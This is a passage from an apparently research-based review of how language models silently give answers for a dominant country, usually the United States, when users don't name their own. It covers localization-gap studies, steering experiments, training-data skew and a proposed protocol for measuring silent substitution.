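In Japan most pumpkins are green. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question mentioned Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap:

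**gap = accuracy in English with the country stated − accuracy in the local language with no country stated**

The researchers measured this with about 12,000 two-option questions for Turkey, Russia, France, Bangladesh and the United States. One question was whether the user is more likely to be named Sergey or Bill. Another was whether the most common alcoholic drink "around here" is rakı or whiskey. To make the country explicit, they put a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" before the question.

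Across seven models, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it was smaller in larger models. It fell from 37 points in the small version of Llama 3.1 to 20 in the large one, and from 35 to 22 between the smaller and larger versions of Gemma 2. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali. This means Aya scored at most 32% in Bengali, while guessing would score 50%, so it must have favoured the wrong option, which was usually American, or often failed to give a valid answer.

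### Why a large gap points to unused knowledge

As with the emergency number for Spain, a model that answers correctly only when the user states their country already had the fact, because "I live in Turkey" doesn't supply it. A model without the fact would do badly whether or not the country was stated, so the gap between its two scores would be small.

Here are three invented models:

| | Country stated | Local language only | Gap | Likely explanation |
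|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 55% | 35 points | Has the knowledge but often doesn't use it |
| Model B | 55% | 52% | 3 points | Lacks the knowledge |
| Model C | 90% | 88% | 2 points | Has the knowledge and uses it |

A small gap is therefore ambiguous, since it fits both the worst model and the best one.

Mor-Lan and colleagues criticize benchmarks that name the culture in every question. Such a benchmark measures only the "country stated" column, so it can't detect whether a model defaults to a dominant culture. It would rank models A and C equal, although A would give far worse answers than C to a Turkish speaker who never mentions Turkey.

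The gap is an imperfect measure because it compares English with another language. A model that reads Bengali badly will have a large gap even if it never defaults to America. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) proposes measuring how much the change of language matters for questions that need no local knowledge, and subtracting that from the gap. If a model did 20 points worse in Bengali on questions about Bangladesh and 15 points worse on neutral questions, only 5 points would reflect access to local knowledge. But poor reading probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because Veselovsky and colleagues found that models gave local answers most consistently when the question was in the local language and also stated the country.

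Refusals also widen the gap. When no country was given, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about the user's city and 32% of those about the user's name. Refusing is a sensible reaction to being asked to guess a stranger's name.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of question. These are the results for the smaller Gemma 2 model:

| Questions | Local language only | Country stated | Difference |
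|---|---|---|---|
| The user's city | 42.6% | 100% | 57 points |
| The user's name | 60.7% | 90.9% | 30 points |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws, written by an OpenAI model | 55.7% | 78.6% | 23 points |
| Customs, from an earlier test called CulturalBench | 75.2% | 86.0% | 11 points |

The city questions have the biggest gap but are the weakest evidence about customs, because once the user has said "I live in Turkey", the model only has to know that Istanbul is in Turkey and Chicago isn't. The gap is smallest for CulturalBench, possibly because its wrong options weren't always American customs, so an American default would often not have led to a wrong answer. The combined figures for all questions therefore probably overstate the problem for customs.

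### When a hint is enough

A single local word can help when users don't name their country. Veselovsky and colleagues put one such word before each question, such as "baklava", "Istanbul" or "lira" for Turkey, and the gap shrank greatly for every model and language. Real conversations may include such words, so models may do better in them than in the test, as with LocQA's questions.

Hints helped less in a harder test. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote nearly 5,000 English chats that each ended with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. Earlier in the chat, the user might mention buying the thermometer from Fnac.com, a French shop. The model had instructions to suit its answer to the user, so the right reply would be in Celsius.

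When asked directly, the best model from each developer could name the user's country about 80% of the time with one hint, and almost always with two. But the models chose the right units or currency much less often. Most did better when the user said "I am from France", and better still when the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering. With that instruction, the larger models nearly closed the gap. Without it, they recognised the country and knew its units, but didn't reliably use that knowledge in their answers.

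The two results are compatible. In the first test, the local word came right before the question and the model chose between two answers. In the second, the hint was in an earlier message and the model had to produce the unit itself.

### Manners

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) presents CultureLens, the largest recent test of everyday manners. It has 9,261 situations from 75 countries, based on an online guide to national customs. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. According to the guide, hosts in Indonesia don't open gifts straight away. The researchers asked three models about each situation, with and without naming the country.

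| Free answers that matched the local custom | No country | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 51.9% | 74.5% |

When the question named no country, answers matched the customs of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. All the questions were in English, so assuming an English-speaking country was a defensible guess, but someone in Jakarta who writes in English would still get the wrong advice.

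The researchers also read 45 of the answers that went against the customs of those 70 countries. All but one recommended a specific behaviour, such as filling a silence in a meeting or calling a colleague by their first name. Several would sound like ordinary good manners to a reader who didn't know they were local customs.

Multiple-choice questions missed most of the problem. When the models only had to choose between two behaviours, the advantage of the five English-speaking countries was at most 11 points, and for Gemma it disappeared. A model may recognise the local custom on a list but not recommend it when it has no list to choose from. So a test that offers answer choices can miss much of the default, even if its questions don't name the country.

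Models can give their default answer even when the user describes a different custom, though naming the country makes this less likely. One prompt said that people generally point with their chin, which is true in Samoa, but didn't name the country. Gemma called it a trick question and said that people point with a finger. When the prompt also named Samoa, Gemma accepted the custom. Across the 70 countries, when a true custom differed from a model's usual answer, the model followed the custom 61% to 67% of the time without the country named and 88% to 92% with it.

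### When naming the country doesn't help

*Taarof* is an Iranian form of politeness in which people often say things they don't literally mean. An Iranian taxi driver may say the ride is free, for example, but the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 situations, most of which called for taarof. When the prompts were in English and named Iran, the models responded properly to the taarof situations only 34% to 42% of the time. Native Persian speakers scored 82% and non-Iranians 42%.

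Removing the mention of Iran made little difference to the three larger models. On its own, this would suggest that they didn't know the custom. But when the researchers translated the situations into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 37% to 69%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The models knew much more about taarof than their English answers showed. A test that measured their knowledge only in English, even with the country named, would have missed this.

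Models do seem to lack some other knowledge. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), models shown a picture of orange bags beside a rural road in Korea identified them as road safety markers or wasp traps, but they were sandbags for winter snow. When the researchers made vague questions more explicit, the share of the remaining errors that came from missing cultural knowledge rose from 12.7% to 19.0%, which shows that clearer questions can't fix every error. The rise doesn't mean that the models' knowledge got worse, because the percentages are shares of errors, not of all answers.

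### Finding the unused knowledge inside a model

Veselovsky and colleagues also looked for the point inside the smaller Gemma 2 model where the country affects the answer. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an internal state. The researchers ran a question that stated the country, copied the state at the last word, and pasted it into a run of the same question without the country.

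They labelled the options A and B in the first run and 1 and 2 in the second. If the state pasted from the first run contained only a finished answer, the model would reply with a letter. With states from roughly layers 23 to 30, it often replied with the number of the local option. The state carried information about the country, and the model used it to answer the new question. States from questions in the local language that named no country had a weaker effect at the same layers. This suggests that the language indicates the country to the model in the same way, but less strongly.

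The researchers then tried to strengthen this effect without changing the question, a technique called *steering*. They averaged the internal states for questions that stated the country, subtracted the average for the same questions without it, and added the result while the model answered:

**new state = old state + strength × (average with the country − average without it)**

With this change, the model's local answers rose from 43% to 80% on the city questions and from 61% to 74% on the names. An adjustment calculated only from the names also improved the answers about cities, so it did more than teach the model a list of names. On CulturalBench, however, steering raised the score only from 75% to 77–78%. The experiment is good evidence that the model can give local answers without being told the country, but weaker evidence that steering would correct its advice about customs.

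An adjustment averaged from other countries also helped. For Turkish, it raised local answers from 56% to 68%, compared with 91% when the user stated the country. To check whether the adjustment only made the model avoid the American option, the researchers added options from all five countries. It still raised Turkish answers from 29% to 44%, but French ones rose only from 23% to 29%.

Steering also introduced new substitutions. When the researchers asked for a traditional dance and steered the model towards Bangladesh, it described Bharatanatyam, which it correctly placed in India. Steering towards Turkey produced the dabke, a dance from Lebanon, Syria and their neighbours.

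Arif and colleagues found a sign of the default inside their three models. They measured how much naming a country in a question changed the models' internal state, and of all 75 countries, the United States changed it least. When a question named no country, the models were already close to the state they would have reached if it had named the United States. Naming a country also tended to improve answers more when it changed the state more, though this is only a correlation.

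### The cost of naming a culture

Stating the country can make a model's writing more uniform and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues gave models 24 writing tasks, such as a bedtime story or an explanation of photosynthesis, repeated each one 30 times, and measured how similar the results were in meaning. Stating the country raised the similarity score from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma 2 model, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, which is hardly more than chance variation.

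GPT-4o, as judge, also found the texts more stereotyped when the prompt stated the country. In every language except French, steered texts were less stereotyped than texts from prompts that stated the country, and the judge found them truer to the culture in every language except Turkish. Few of these tasks needed a country. A user who mentions Turkey while asking about photosynthesis may get unwanted Turkish details, but one who asks about table manners needs the local answer.

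Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, found more extreme repetition. They asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors from particular cultures and told it to avoid clichés. Of 20 Indian metaphors for death, 17 compared it to a clay pot that breaks and releases its air into the sky. Most of the Chinese ones were about a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

### The default is not always American

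The metaphor study also tested which culture the model's answers resemble when the prompt names none. Chang and colleagues collected 20 metaphors for each of five ideas, once for each of the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and once with no culture named. They compared the meanings of the metaphors numerically. The table shows the statistically significant differences.

| Idea | With no culture named, closer to the US than to | Closer to another country than to the US |
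|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | None |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | None |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |
| Success | None | Japan |
| Family | None | None |

Only six of the 20 comparisons favoured the United States, and 12 showed no clear difference. The results for freedom and success are the weakest, and in 20 comparisons one or two like them could easily occur by chance. The results for death are statistically strong but hard to interpret, because nearly all the Indian metaphors are about a clay pot, and almost anything else will seem far from India, whether or not it is American. The study covers only one model and only English. Because no metaphor is the correct one for a country, the study measures which country the model's default leans towards rather than silent substitution.

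Models also mix American and non-American defaults when they answer practical questions. When Miao and colleagues gave no hint about the user, many models said they couldn't tell the country, and the United States was the most common guess among the rest. One Qwen model chose it 94% of the time. The models nearly always gave prices in dollars, but they mostly gave measurements in metric units, which Americans seldom use in everyday life. A user in France who gave no hint would therefore probably get temperatures in Celsius but prices in dollars instead of euros.

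## Why do models settle on the dominant context?

Several causes probably combine. The text that models learn from favours some countries, and later training can strengthen that preference. When a model has to give one answer, it tends to give the likeliest one every time, so even a slight preference can determine the answer everyone gets. Researchers have measured a preference at several of these stages, but they haven't retrained a model on balanced text to see whether its default changes, so nobody knows how much each stage contributes.

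### The text that models learn from

A model learns most of what it knows from a huge collection of text, much of it web pages. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models write American English by default. They also searched six of these collections for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour" or "elevator" and "lift", and calculated how often the American form of each pair appeared.

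| Collection | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (unpublished novels) | 87% | 75% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 61% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75% | 67% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77% | 68% |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 76% | 66% |
| Dolma (mixed) | 77% | 68% |

These counts are rough. Americans also use "lift" as a verb, which inflates the British share, and some British publishers prefer "organize", which inflates the American one. The American lead may also be in proportion to population. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so if everyone in the two countries wrote the same amount, about 83% of their text would be American. But India, Nigeria, Australia and many other countries mostly follow British spelling, so British forms would probably be much more common if people there had written as much of the web.

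To look beyond single words, Nayeem and Rafiei used DIALIGN, the phrase-comparison method that also labelled the models' answers in their test. It ignores phrases that contain names or consist only of words like "of" and "the". Every other phrase counts towards American or British English with this weight, where A and B are its frequencies in American and British books published since 1950:

**weight = |log₂(A ÷ B)| × |A − B| ÷ (A + B)**

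If the phrase includes a word from the 1,813 pairs, DIALIGN multiplies the weight by 1.5. With invented frequencies, a short text might work out like this:

| Phrase | A | B | Weight | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the elevator" | 4 | 1 | 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8 | American |
| "waited half an hour" | 1 | 2 | 1 × 0.33 = 0.33 | British |
| "drank some water" | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither |

The American score is the American total divided by the sum of both totals. Here that is 1.8 ÷ 2.13, or 84%, so DIALIGN labels the text American. It gave the same label to 72% to 80% of the documents sampled from the six collections.

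DIALIGN can't fully separate how people write from what they write about. For example, "the school district" is presumably more common in American books because Americans have school districts. This makes DIALIGN a less pure measure of dialect, but a slightly better guide to whether the training text is about American life.

Spelling alone is weak evidence of which country a text is about. A Brazilian company may describe Brazilian tax law in American spelling, and a model could learn the right rule from it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) offers some direct evidence about content, noting that the training dataset C4 draws heavily on Wikipedia articles, patents and American news.

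Researchers have counted the countries that image captions refer to. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined four collections and found that the United States was the most common country in each, with 14% to 21% of the captions that the researchers could match to a country. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that English captions over-represent the United States, Britain and Canada, while Japanese captions refer most often to Japan. Chatbots learn mainly from other kinds of text, but if that text has a similar mix, the United States would be the most likely country in English, though well short of a majority. Other languages would have their own dominant countries, as Chinese does in Wang and Suresh's test.

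### From text to predictions

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Nayeem and Rafiei found that most models' tokenizers, which split text into these tokens, use fewer for American forms than for British ones. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses an average of 2.21 tokens for an American vocabulary word and 2.57 for its British counterpart. The gap is smaller for spelling, and some of it must be due to British spellings often being a letter longer.

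Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. The tokenizer of StableLM-2, a British model, splits every word in the 1,813 spelling pairs exactly as GPT-4's does. Shared tokenizers may help explain why models from different countries favour the same spelling. They probably have little to do with factual defaults, since the way a tokenizer splits "emergency number" doesn't favour 911 over 112.

In a more telling test, Nayeem and Rafiei took sentences such as "The word is color", swapped in the British spelling, and compared the probabilities that models gave the two versions. They kept only pairs with equal numbers of tokens, so that length couldn't explain the result. All ten models they tested, five base models and their tuned versions, gave the American version a higher probability.

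The preference was stronger after tuning in all five families, by about 10% in Ministral and 90% in StableLM. At the average gap, the American version of a six-token sentence would be about three times as probable as the British one in the Llama base model, and about five times as probable in the tuned model.

The data developers use for tuning could be responsible. In 21 public tuning datasets, 76% of the matching words were American, and the share rose to 81% in the datasets that teach models which answers people prefer or which are safe. But tuning may also make models' predictions more confident in general, which would widen the gap without any new American text. Nayeem and Rafiei say only controlled experiments, such as retraining on rebalanced data, could separate the causes.

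### How much does population explain?

Countries with more people usually produce more text. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared each place's representation score in LocQA, where a score above 1 means that models favour the place, with the number of people there who speak the language. The scores followed the logarithm of the population better than the population itself:

**score ≈ constant + 0.19 × log₁₀(number of speakers)**

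Each tenfold increase in speakers adds about 0.19 to a country's score. If a country with 1 million speakers scored 0.8, one with 10 million would score about 0.99, and one with 100 million about 1.18. Larger countries score higher, but not nearly in proportion to their population.

The fit has an R² of 0.41, so population accounts for 41% of the variation in scores. A straight-line fit to the raw population has an R² of only 0.14. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines", which is too strong for a relationship this loose. Spain and Mexico are both over-represented, for example, although Mexico has more than twice as many people.

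Models learn from text, so a country's wealth, internet access and publishing industry probably matter in addition to its population. Measuring how much text each country produces would be a more direct test, but Mor-Lan and colleagues didn't do this.

Some of the unexplained variation may also come from LocQA's questions. The three about leisure and culture produced by far the most uneven treatment of countries that share a language. One of them asks whether the national football team has ever won the World Cup. A model that answers in Spanish by listing the Spanish-speaking winners will name Argentina, Spain and Uruguay, regardless of their populations.

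Population also can't explain why American answers appear in languages such as Korean and Italian, whose speakers mostly live elsewhere.

### Does instruction tuning erase local answers?

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In every model family, the American bias was higher after tuning. But the tuned models tended to treat countries more evenly when they shared a language, with less preference for Spain and Mexico over countries like Bolivia and Honduras.

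The researchers think tuning increases American bias and also makes the treatment of countries more even because tuned models list more answers. A base model might answer a question in Spanish with one country's rule, while the tuned version, trained to be helpful, gives several. The extra answers cover more Spanish-speaking countries, but the one added is usually American. Across the models, the increase in the number of answers correlated at 0.95 with the increase in American bias, but only at 0.47 with the more even treatment of countries. The weaker correlation could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.146).

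The counting method partly guarantees the 0.95 correlation. The judge model could record only the correct answers for places where the language is spoken, plus the American answer. When a model replied in Korean with the phone codes for Korea, the United States and Japan, the judge could count the American code as an extra but not the Japanese one. Four of the 11 languages have only one country in LocQA, so for those languages the only second country's answer the judge could record was the American one. The correlation therefore can't show that models add American answers more often than, say, British or Japanese ones.

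The explanation also complicates the claim that tuning erases local answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues write that current training methods sacrifice cultural nuance, but their measure of American bias rises whenever a model adds the American answer, even next to a correct local one. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each answer 100 questions in Korean:

| Reply contains | Base model | Tuned model |
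|---|---|---|
| Only the local answer | 70 | 20 |
| The local and the American answer | 0 | 60 |
| Only the American answer | 30 | 20 |

Suppose the American answer appears in 30 of the base model's replies and 80 of the tuned model's, but the number of Koreans who get only the American answer falls from 30 to 20. Tuning would then have raised the measured American bias by 50 points while reducing silent substitution. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to compare each base model with its tuned version, counting replies that add the American answer to the local one separately from replies that give it instead.

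Real tuned models may list even more answers than the comparison suggests, because the solved examples before each question encouraged short replies.

Tuning can't be the only source of the bias, because larger base models already showed more of it than smaller ones. The effects of tuning also differ between developers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested what models do when a person's wishes conflict with a cultural norm, and found that tuning made DeepSeek and Mistral models follow the norm more often but made Llama and Qwen models side more with the person. Findings from one model family may therefore not apply to another.

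### How 60% becomes 100%

A model could know exactly what share of people mean each country and still fail everyone who means the less common one. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question that has different answers in countries A and B. Of these, 600 mean A and 400 mean B, and nothing in the question shows which.

| What the model does | Right for A | Right for B | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers for A | 600 | 0 | 600 |
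| Answers for A 60% of the time and B 40% | 360 | 160 | 520 |
| Always answers for B | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Suppose 60% of users mean country A and the rest mean country B. If a model must give one answer and the only goal is to be right as often as possible, it should always answer for A. All of its answers are then about A, even though only 60% of users meant A. This requires no prejudice against B, and a better estimate of the 60% wouldn't change it. With many countries, the most common one could be the answer every time with a much smaller share, such as the 14% to 21% that the United States has in image captions.

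A model's settings can have much the same effect. A model gives each possible next token a probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. Suppose a single token decided the country, and the model gave country A 60% and country B 40%. At a temperature of 1, it would pick B four times in ten. Wang and Suresh ran their models at 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so A's share would rise from 60% to 98%. Another of their settings, which discards the least likely tokens, would then remove B completely. A user who suspected a mistake and asked again would get A again.

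Training can widen the gap before anyone chooses a temperature. Many developers train models to earn high scores, called rewards, for answers that people prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics of this method. If every answer for A earns the same amount more than every answer for B, the ideal result of the training is:

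**new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(β × reward gap)**

Here β is the strength of the training. In the example, suppose an answer earns 1 point from each person whose country it fits and 0 from everyone else. Answers for A then earn 0.6 points on average and answers for B earn 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The odds of A start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. With β at 10, they rise to about 11, so the model answers for A 92% of the time. With β at 20, it answers for A 99% of the time.

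*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this kind of narrowing, often blamed on badly designed rewards, comes from maximising the average reward itself, even when several answers are valid. That fits the example, where B disappears even though the reward is accurate.

Dierking and colleagues also showed how quickly a default can become fixed. They trained models to favour one side of everyday disagreements, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. With the simplest training method, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions before they had processed even a small part of the training data. The effect extended to work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. But these were questions of value, and the training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show that commercial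 training fixes a default country in the same way.

### What one cue changes

A cue can rescue some of the people who mean B. Suppose 30% of them use a certain local word in their question, compared with 5% of those who mean A. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who uses the word means B:

**P(B | word) = P(word | B) × P(B) ÷ [P(word | B) × P(B) + P(word | A) × P(A)]**

The probability that someone who uses the word means B is 0.3 × 0.4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6), or 80%. Out of 1,000 people, 120 of those who mean B use the word and only 30 of those who mean A do, so the model should answer for B when the word appears. It would then be right for 690 people, instead of the 600 it gets right by always answering for A.

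The other 280 people who mean B don't use the word, so they all still get A's answer. The model should now give A a higher probability when the word is missing, because 570 of the remaining 850 people, or 67%, mean A.

A weak cue may not change the answer the user sees. If 10% of the people who mean B use the word and 8% of those who mean A do, the probability of B rises from 40% to 45%, so the model still answers for A. To change the answer in this example, a cue has to be more than 1.5 times as common among people who mean B as among those who mean A. The cue has to be stronger when A is more dominant, and if 90% of people meant A, it would have to be more than nine times as common.

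Bayes' rule describes how a model should use a cue, but models often don't follow it. In the thermometer test by Miao and colleagues, models could name the user's country from a hint but still answered in the wrong units.

Training may be part of the reason. As Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side on a question of values, the models got worse at taking the other side when told to, and eventually chose the trained side whatever the instruction. In most of these failures, the models also failed to recognise which answer matched the instruction. When the researchers gave a Llama model extra practice at matching answers to sides, its ability to follow instructions recovered from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed mostly the same. If countries work like values in this respect, developers could make a model respond better to cues about the user's country without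 changing the country it assumes when there are none.

### Pressure to give one answer

A model can avoid silently choosing between countries A and B by giving both answers with labels, asking which country the user means, or saying which one it has assumed. A demand for a single answer rules out the first two options and discourages the third, because adding "in A" looks unnecessary.

Suppose a model with no such demand compares the two countries in 60% of its replies, answers only for A in 30%, and answers only for B in 10%. If the demand removes the comparisons and the other replies keep their proportions, A's share rises to 75%. If the model instead always picks the likelier country, A's share rises to 100%. In both cases, the model's estimate of who is asking hasn't changed, but people who mean B lose the comparisons that would have helped them.

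Wang and Suresh's "single best response" instruction removed comparisons in this way, cutting them to less than 1% of answers.

Developers may unintentionally create similar pressure during training. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that the people who rate answers for training usually see only the model's next reply. Because they never see the better answer that a question such as "Which country are you in?" would lead to, the question looks like a delay and a confident answer looks complete. The researchers suspect that this teaches models to guess. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of "football".

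Researchers tested a way to reduce guessing by having simulated users answer a model's clarifying questions and then rating the final answers. Small models trained on these ratings scored 4% to 5% higher at giving each user the answer they wanted than models trained on ordinary ratings. This shows that the way people rate answers can affect whether a model guesses or asks, but not that it caused the guessing in GPT-4 or Gemini. Two years later, *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying questions from models as rare in practice.

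## How can the rate of silent substitution be measured?

To measure the rate of silent substitution, researchers need to know which context each user meant and whether each answer made clear which context it applied to. None of the large studies recorded what users meant, and only WildSEEK checked whether readers could tell that an answer was American. Wang and Suresh also had no separate label for replies that asked which country the user meant.

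Ryan and Hardie knew their questions came from people in England, but they had only 24 answers. Okite and colleagues set the user's country themselves in a larger test of whether models use past chats. Across four models, answers to location-dependent questions suited the user's country 99.7% of the time when the prompt stated the country, 82.6% when it instead included a past chat that revealed the country indirectly, and 9.8% when it included neither the country nor such a chat.

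The other 90.2% isn't a rate of silent substitution, because the judge had to pick the country that each reply seemed most tailored to, and a reply that covered several countries or stayed general counted as a miss. Okite and colleagues report that most replies assumed a Western country, but not how many of those replies named the country. The judge also didn't check the facts, so the 99.7% measures how often replies seemed tailored to the stated country, not whether they got its rules right.

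### A protocol

A better test would have four steps:

1. Choose questions whose answers differ between a dominant context and a less represented one.
2. Decide which context the user means before asking the model anything.
3. Ask each question with no cue, with a weak cue, and with the context named.
4. Sort the answers by what they would give that user.

Suppose the user lives in South Africa, where the legal drinking age is 18, and the dominant context is the United States, where it is 21.

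| Cue | Question |
|---|---|
| None | What is the legal drinking age? |
| Weak | I have 300 rand for birthday drinks. What is the legal drinking age? |
| Country named | What is the legal drinking age in South Africa? |

Weak cues vary a lot in strength. A mention of the rand points to South Africa and a few of its neighbours, while a mention of dollars fits Americans, Canadians, Australians and many others. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each kind of cue instead of averaging them.

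When a question contains no cue about the country, its wording is the same whichever country the user has in mind, so researchers could score the same answer for users in South Africa, Ireland and India. They should repeat the question in several new chats, because a model may answer differently each time. They also need to turn off memory and check that the chatbot cannot access the user's location, because either could give it a hidden cue.

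The model should answer in its own words. *MAPLE* (2026) includes deliberately vague questions whose correct answer depends on a chosen country, which is close to what the first two steps require. But the questions are multiple choice, so a model can't name the country it has assumed or ask where the user lives.

### Sorting the answers

Seven categories cover the possible replies to the South African user:

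| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Locally correct | "18." |
| Dominant, unflagged | "21." |
| Dominant, scope stated | "In the United States, it's 21." |
| Several contexts | "It's 18 in South Africa and 21 in the United States." |
| Generic | "It varies from country to country." |
| Clarifying question | "Which country are you in?" |
| Other error | "16." |

Only the "dominant, unflagged" answers count as silent substitutions. A generic answer may be useless and a clarifying question may be annoying, but they don't count because neither gives the user another country's rule.

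Longer answers are harder to sort, so researchers need to decide how to classify borderline cases before they start. For example, an answer might mention the IRS but never the United States. Many readers would recognise the American tax agency, but a newcomer to the subject might not. Such an answer would fail under the WildSEEK rubric, which seems the safer choice. Another answer might give American rules for five paragraphs and name the country only in the last line. Ceron and colleagues require the warning to be prominent, but coders would need a more exact rule, such as that it must come before the first figure or deadline.

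### Two rates from the same 200 questions

The basic rate is:

**silent substitution rate = dominant, unflagged answers ÷ questions where the user meant a less represented context and the answers differ**

The top of the fraction counts only answers to the questions in the bottom. Some of these answers are wrong because the model doesn't know the local rule. To remove them, researchers can use the questions that named the context as a test of knowledge:

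**rate with known answers = dominant, unflagged answers to questions the model gets right when the user names the context ÷ all questions it gets right when the user names the context**

This rate uses only questions that also count towards the basic rate. It applies the idea behind the explicit–implicit gap to individual questions, but counts only unflagged answers from the dominant context, not all wrong answers.

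In an invented example, 200 people each ask a model one question in English without naming a country. Sixty are American and 140 are British. The rule is the same in both countries for 20 of the British users' questions, so American rules could give a wrong answer to the other 120. Researchers ask those 120 questions again, this time naming Britain, and the model gets 80 right.

| Answer when no country is named | Knows the British rule | Doesn't know it | Total |
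|---|---|---|---|
| Locally correct | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Dominant, unflagged | 20 | 22 | 42 |
| Dominant, scope stated | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Several contexts | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Generic | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Clarifying question | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Other error | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| All questions | 80 | 40 | 120 |

The basic rate is 42 ÷ 120, or 35%. The rate with known answers is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%, so missing knowledge clearly isn't the whole problem. But the model substitutes the American rule much more often when it doesn't know the British one (22 ÷ 40, or 55%).

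The same 42 silent substitutions could produce several other headlines:

| Questions in the denominator | Calculation | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 42 ÷ 200 | 21% |
| All from British users | 42 ÷ 140 | 30% |
| From British users, where the rules differ | 42 ÷ 120 | 35% |
| The same, but only where the model committed to one answer | 42 ÷ 92 | 46% |

All three figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The 21% is the share of all users who got a silent substitution, and it would fall if more of the users were American, even if the model didn't change. The 35% is the risk for a British user whose question has a different answer in the United States. The 46% leaves out replies that covered several countries, stayed general or asked a question, so it makes a cautious model look worse than it is. A study should publish the full table so that readers can calculate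 the rate they need.

It should also publish the uncertainty. With 120 questions, a measured rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the 25% has a similar margin. That is too few questions to compare two models unless their rates are very different.

Guessing can distort the rate with known answers. A model that knows nothing about British law would still get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, and those questions would wrongly count as known. Repeating the question that names Britain, in different words each time, would catch most of the guesses. The rate also leaves out the 22 British users who got an American rule because the model didn't know theirs, even though they were no better off than the other 20. The basic rate is therefore the better measure of what happens to users, while the rate with known answers shows how much of the problem would remain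 if the model knew more local rules.

Researchers should calculate both rates with no cue and again with a weak one. When the user names the country, only the basic rate is useful. The other rate would be zero by definition, because it includes only questions that the model gets right when the country is named.

### Problems with the questions

The easiest problem to fix is that the intended country and the dominant one sometimes have the same answer. If researchers choose the intended country in advance, they can remove those questions instead of subtracting the expected overlap, as Mor-Lan and colleagues did. Researchers have to compare the meanings of the answers, not just the text, since "two weeks" and "14 days" are the same rule. Questions with many possible answers are best, because a wrong guess on a yes-or-no question looks the same as a substitution.

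A correct answer can also be a coincidence, since many countries have a drinking age of 18. The "locally correct" row therefore overstates how often the model worked out the country, though this doesn't affect the rate.

Translation can add a cue that the researchers didn't intend. Under the LocQA guidelines, translators had to prefer the more official version when a phrase differed between dialects, or the version from the most populous relevant country if the versions were equally official. A Portuguese question could therefore end up in Brazilian wording, and a model that answered it for Brazil would have followed a real cue. This may explain a little of the preference for populous countries that Mor-Lan and colleagues found. It would help to have people in each country write the question in their own words and to test those versions alongside the neutral one.

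Neutral questions are also artificial. Wang and Suresh describe their prompts as "diagnostic probes", not a sample of what people ask. Chat logs contain real questions but rarely record what the user meant. A survey could collect both the question and its intended context. One of WildSEEK's sources is a survey in which about 1,000 people donated up to ten of their own prompts. A similar survey could ask each person which country, school of law or language variety they had in mind, and whether the answer would be different elsewhere. People may not remember, and those who agree to share their chats may not be typical, but researchers would no longer have to guess the context.

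Rules also change, as Mor-Lan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a country raises its notice period for tenants from 30 days to 60, while the dominant country's is 30. A model that answers "30 days" may have used either the dominant country's rule or the old local one. The same ambiguity applies to the chatbots that gave the wrong registration deadline for Nevada. To tell these errors apart, researchers need an answer key that dates each rule and records the previous one. They could then drop questions where the old local rule matches the dominant one.

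### Judges that share the bias

A study with several countries, cues and models produces more answers than people can read. An LLM judge can read them all, but it may have the same default as the models it scores. *Jury Duty* (2026) warns that a judge's cultural assumptions can go unnoticed in its scores. Developers also use such scores in training, so a biased judge could pass its default on to new models.

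Published checks suggest that the judge's task matters a great deal:

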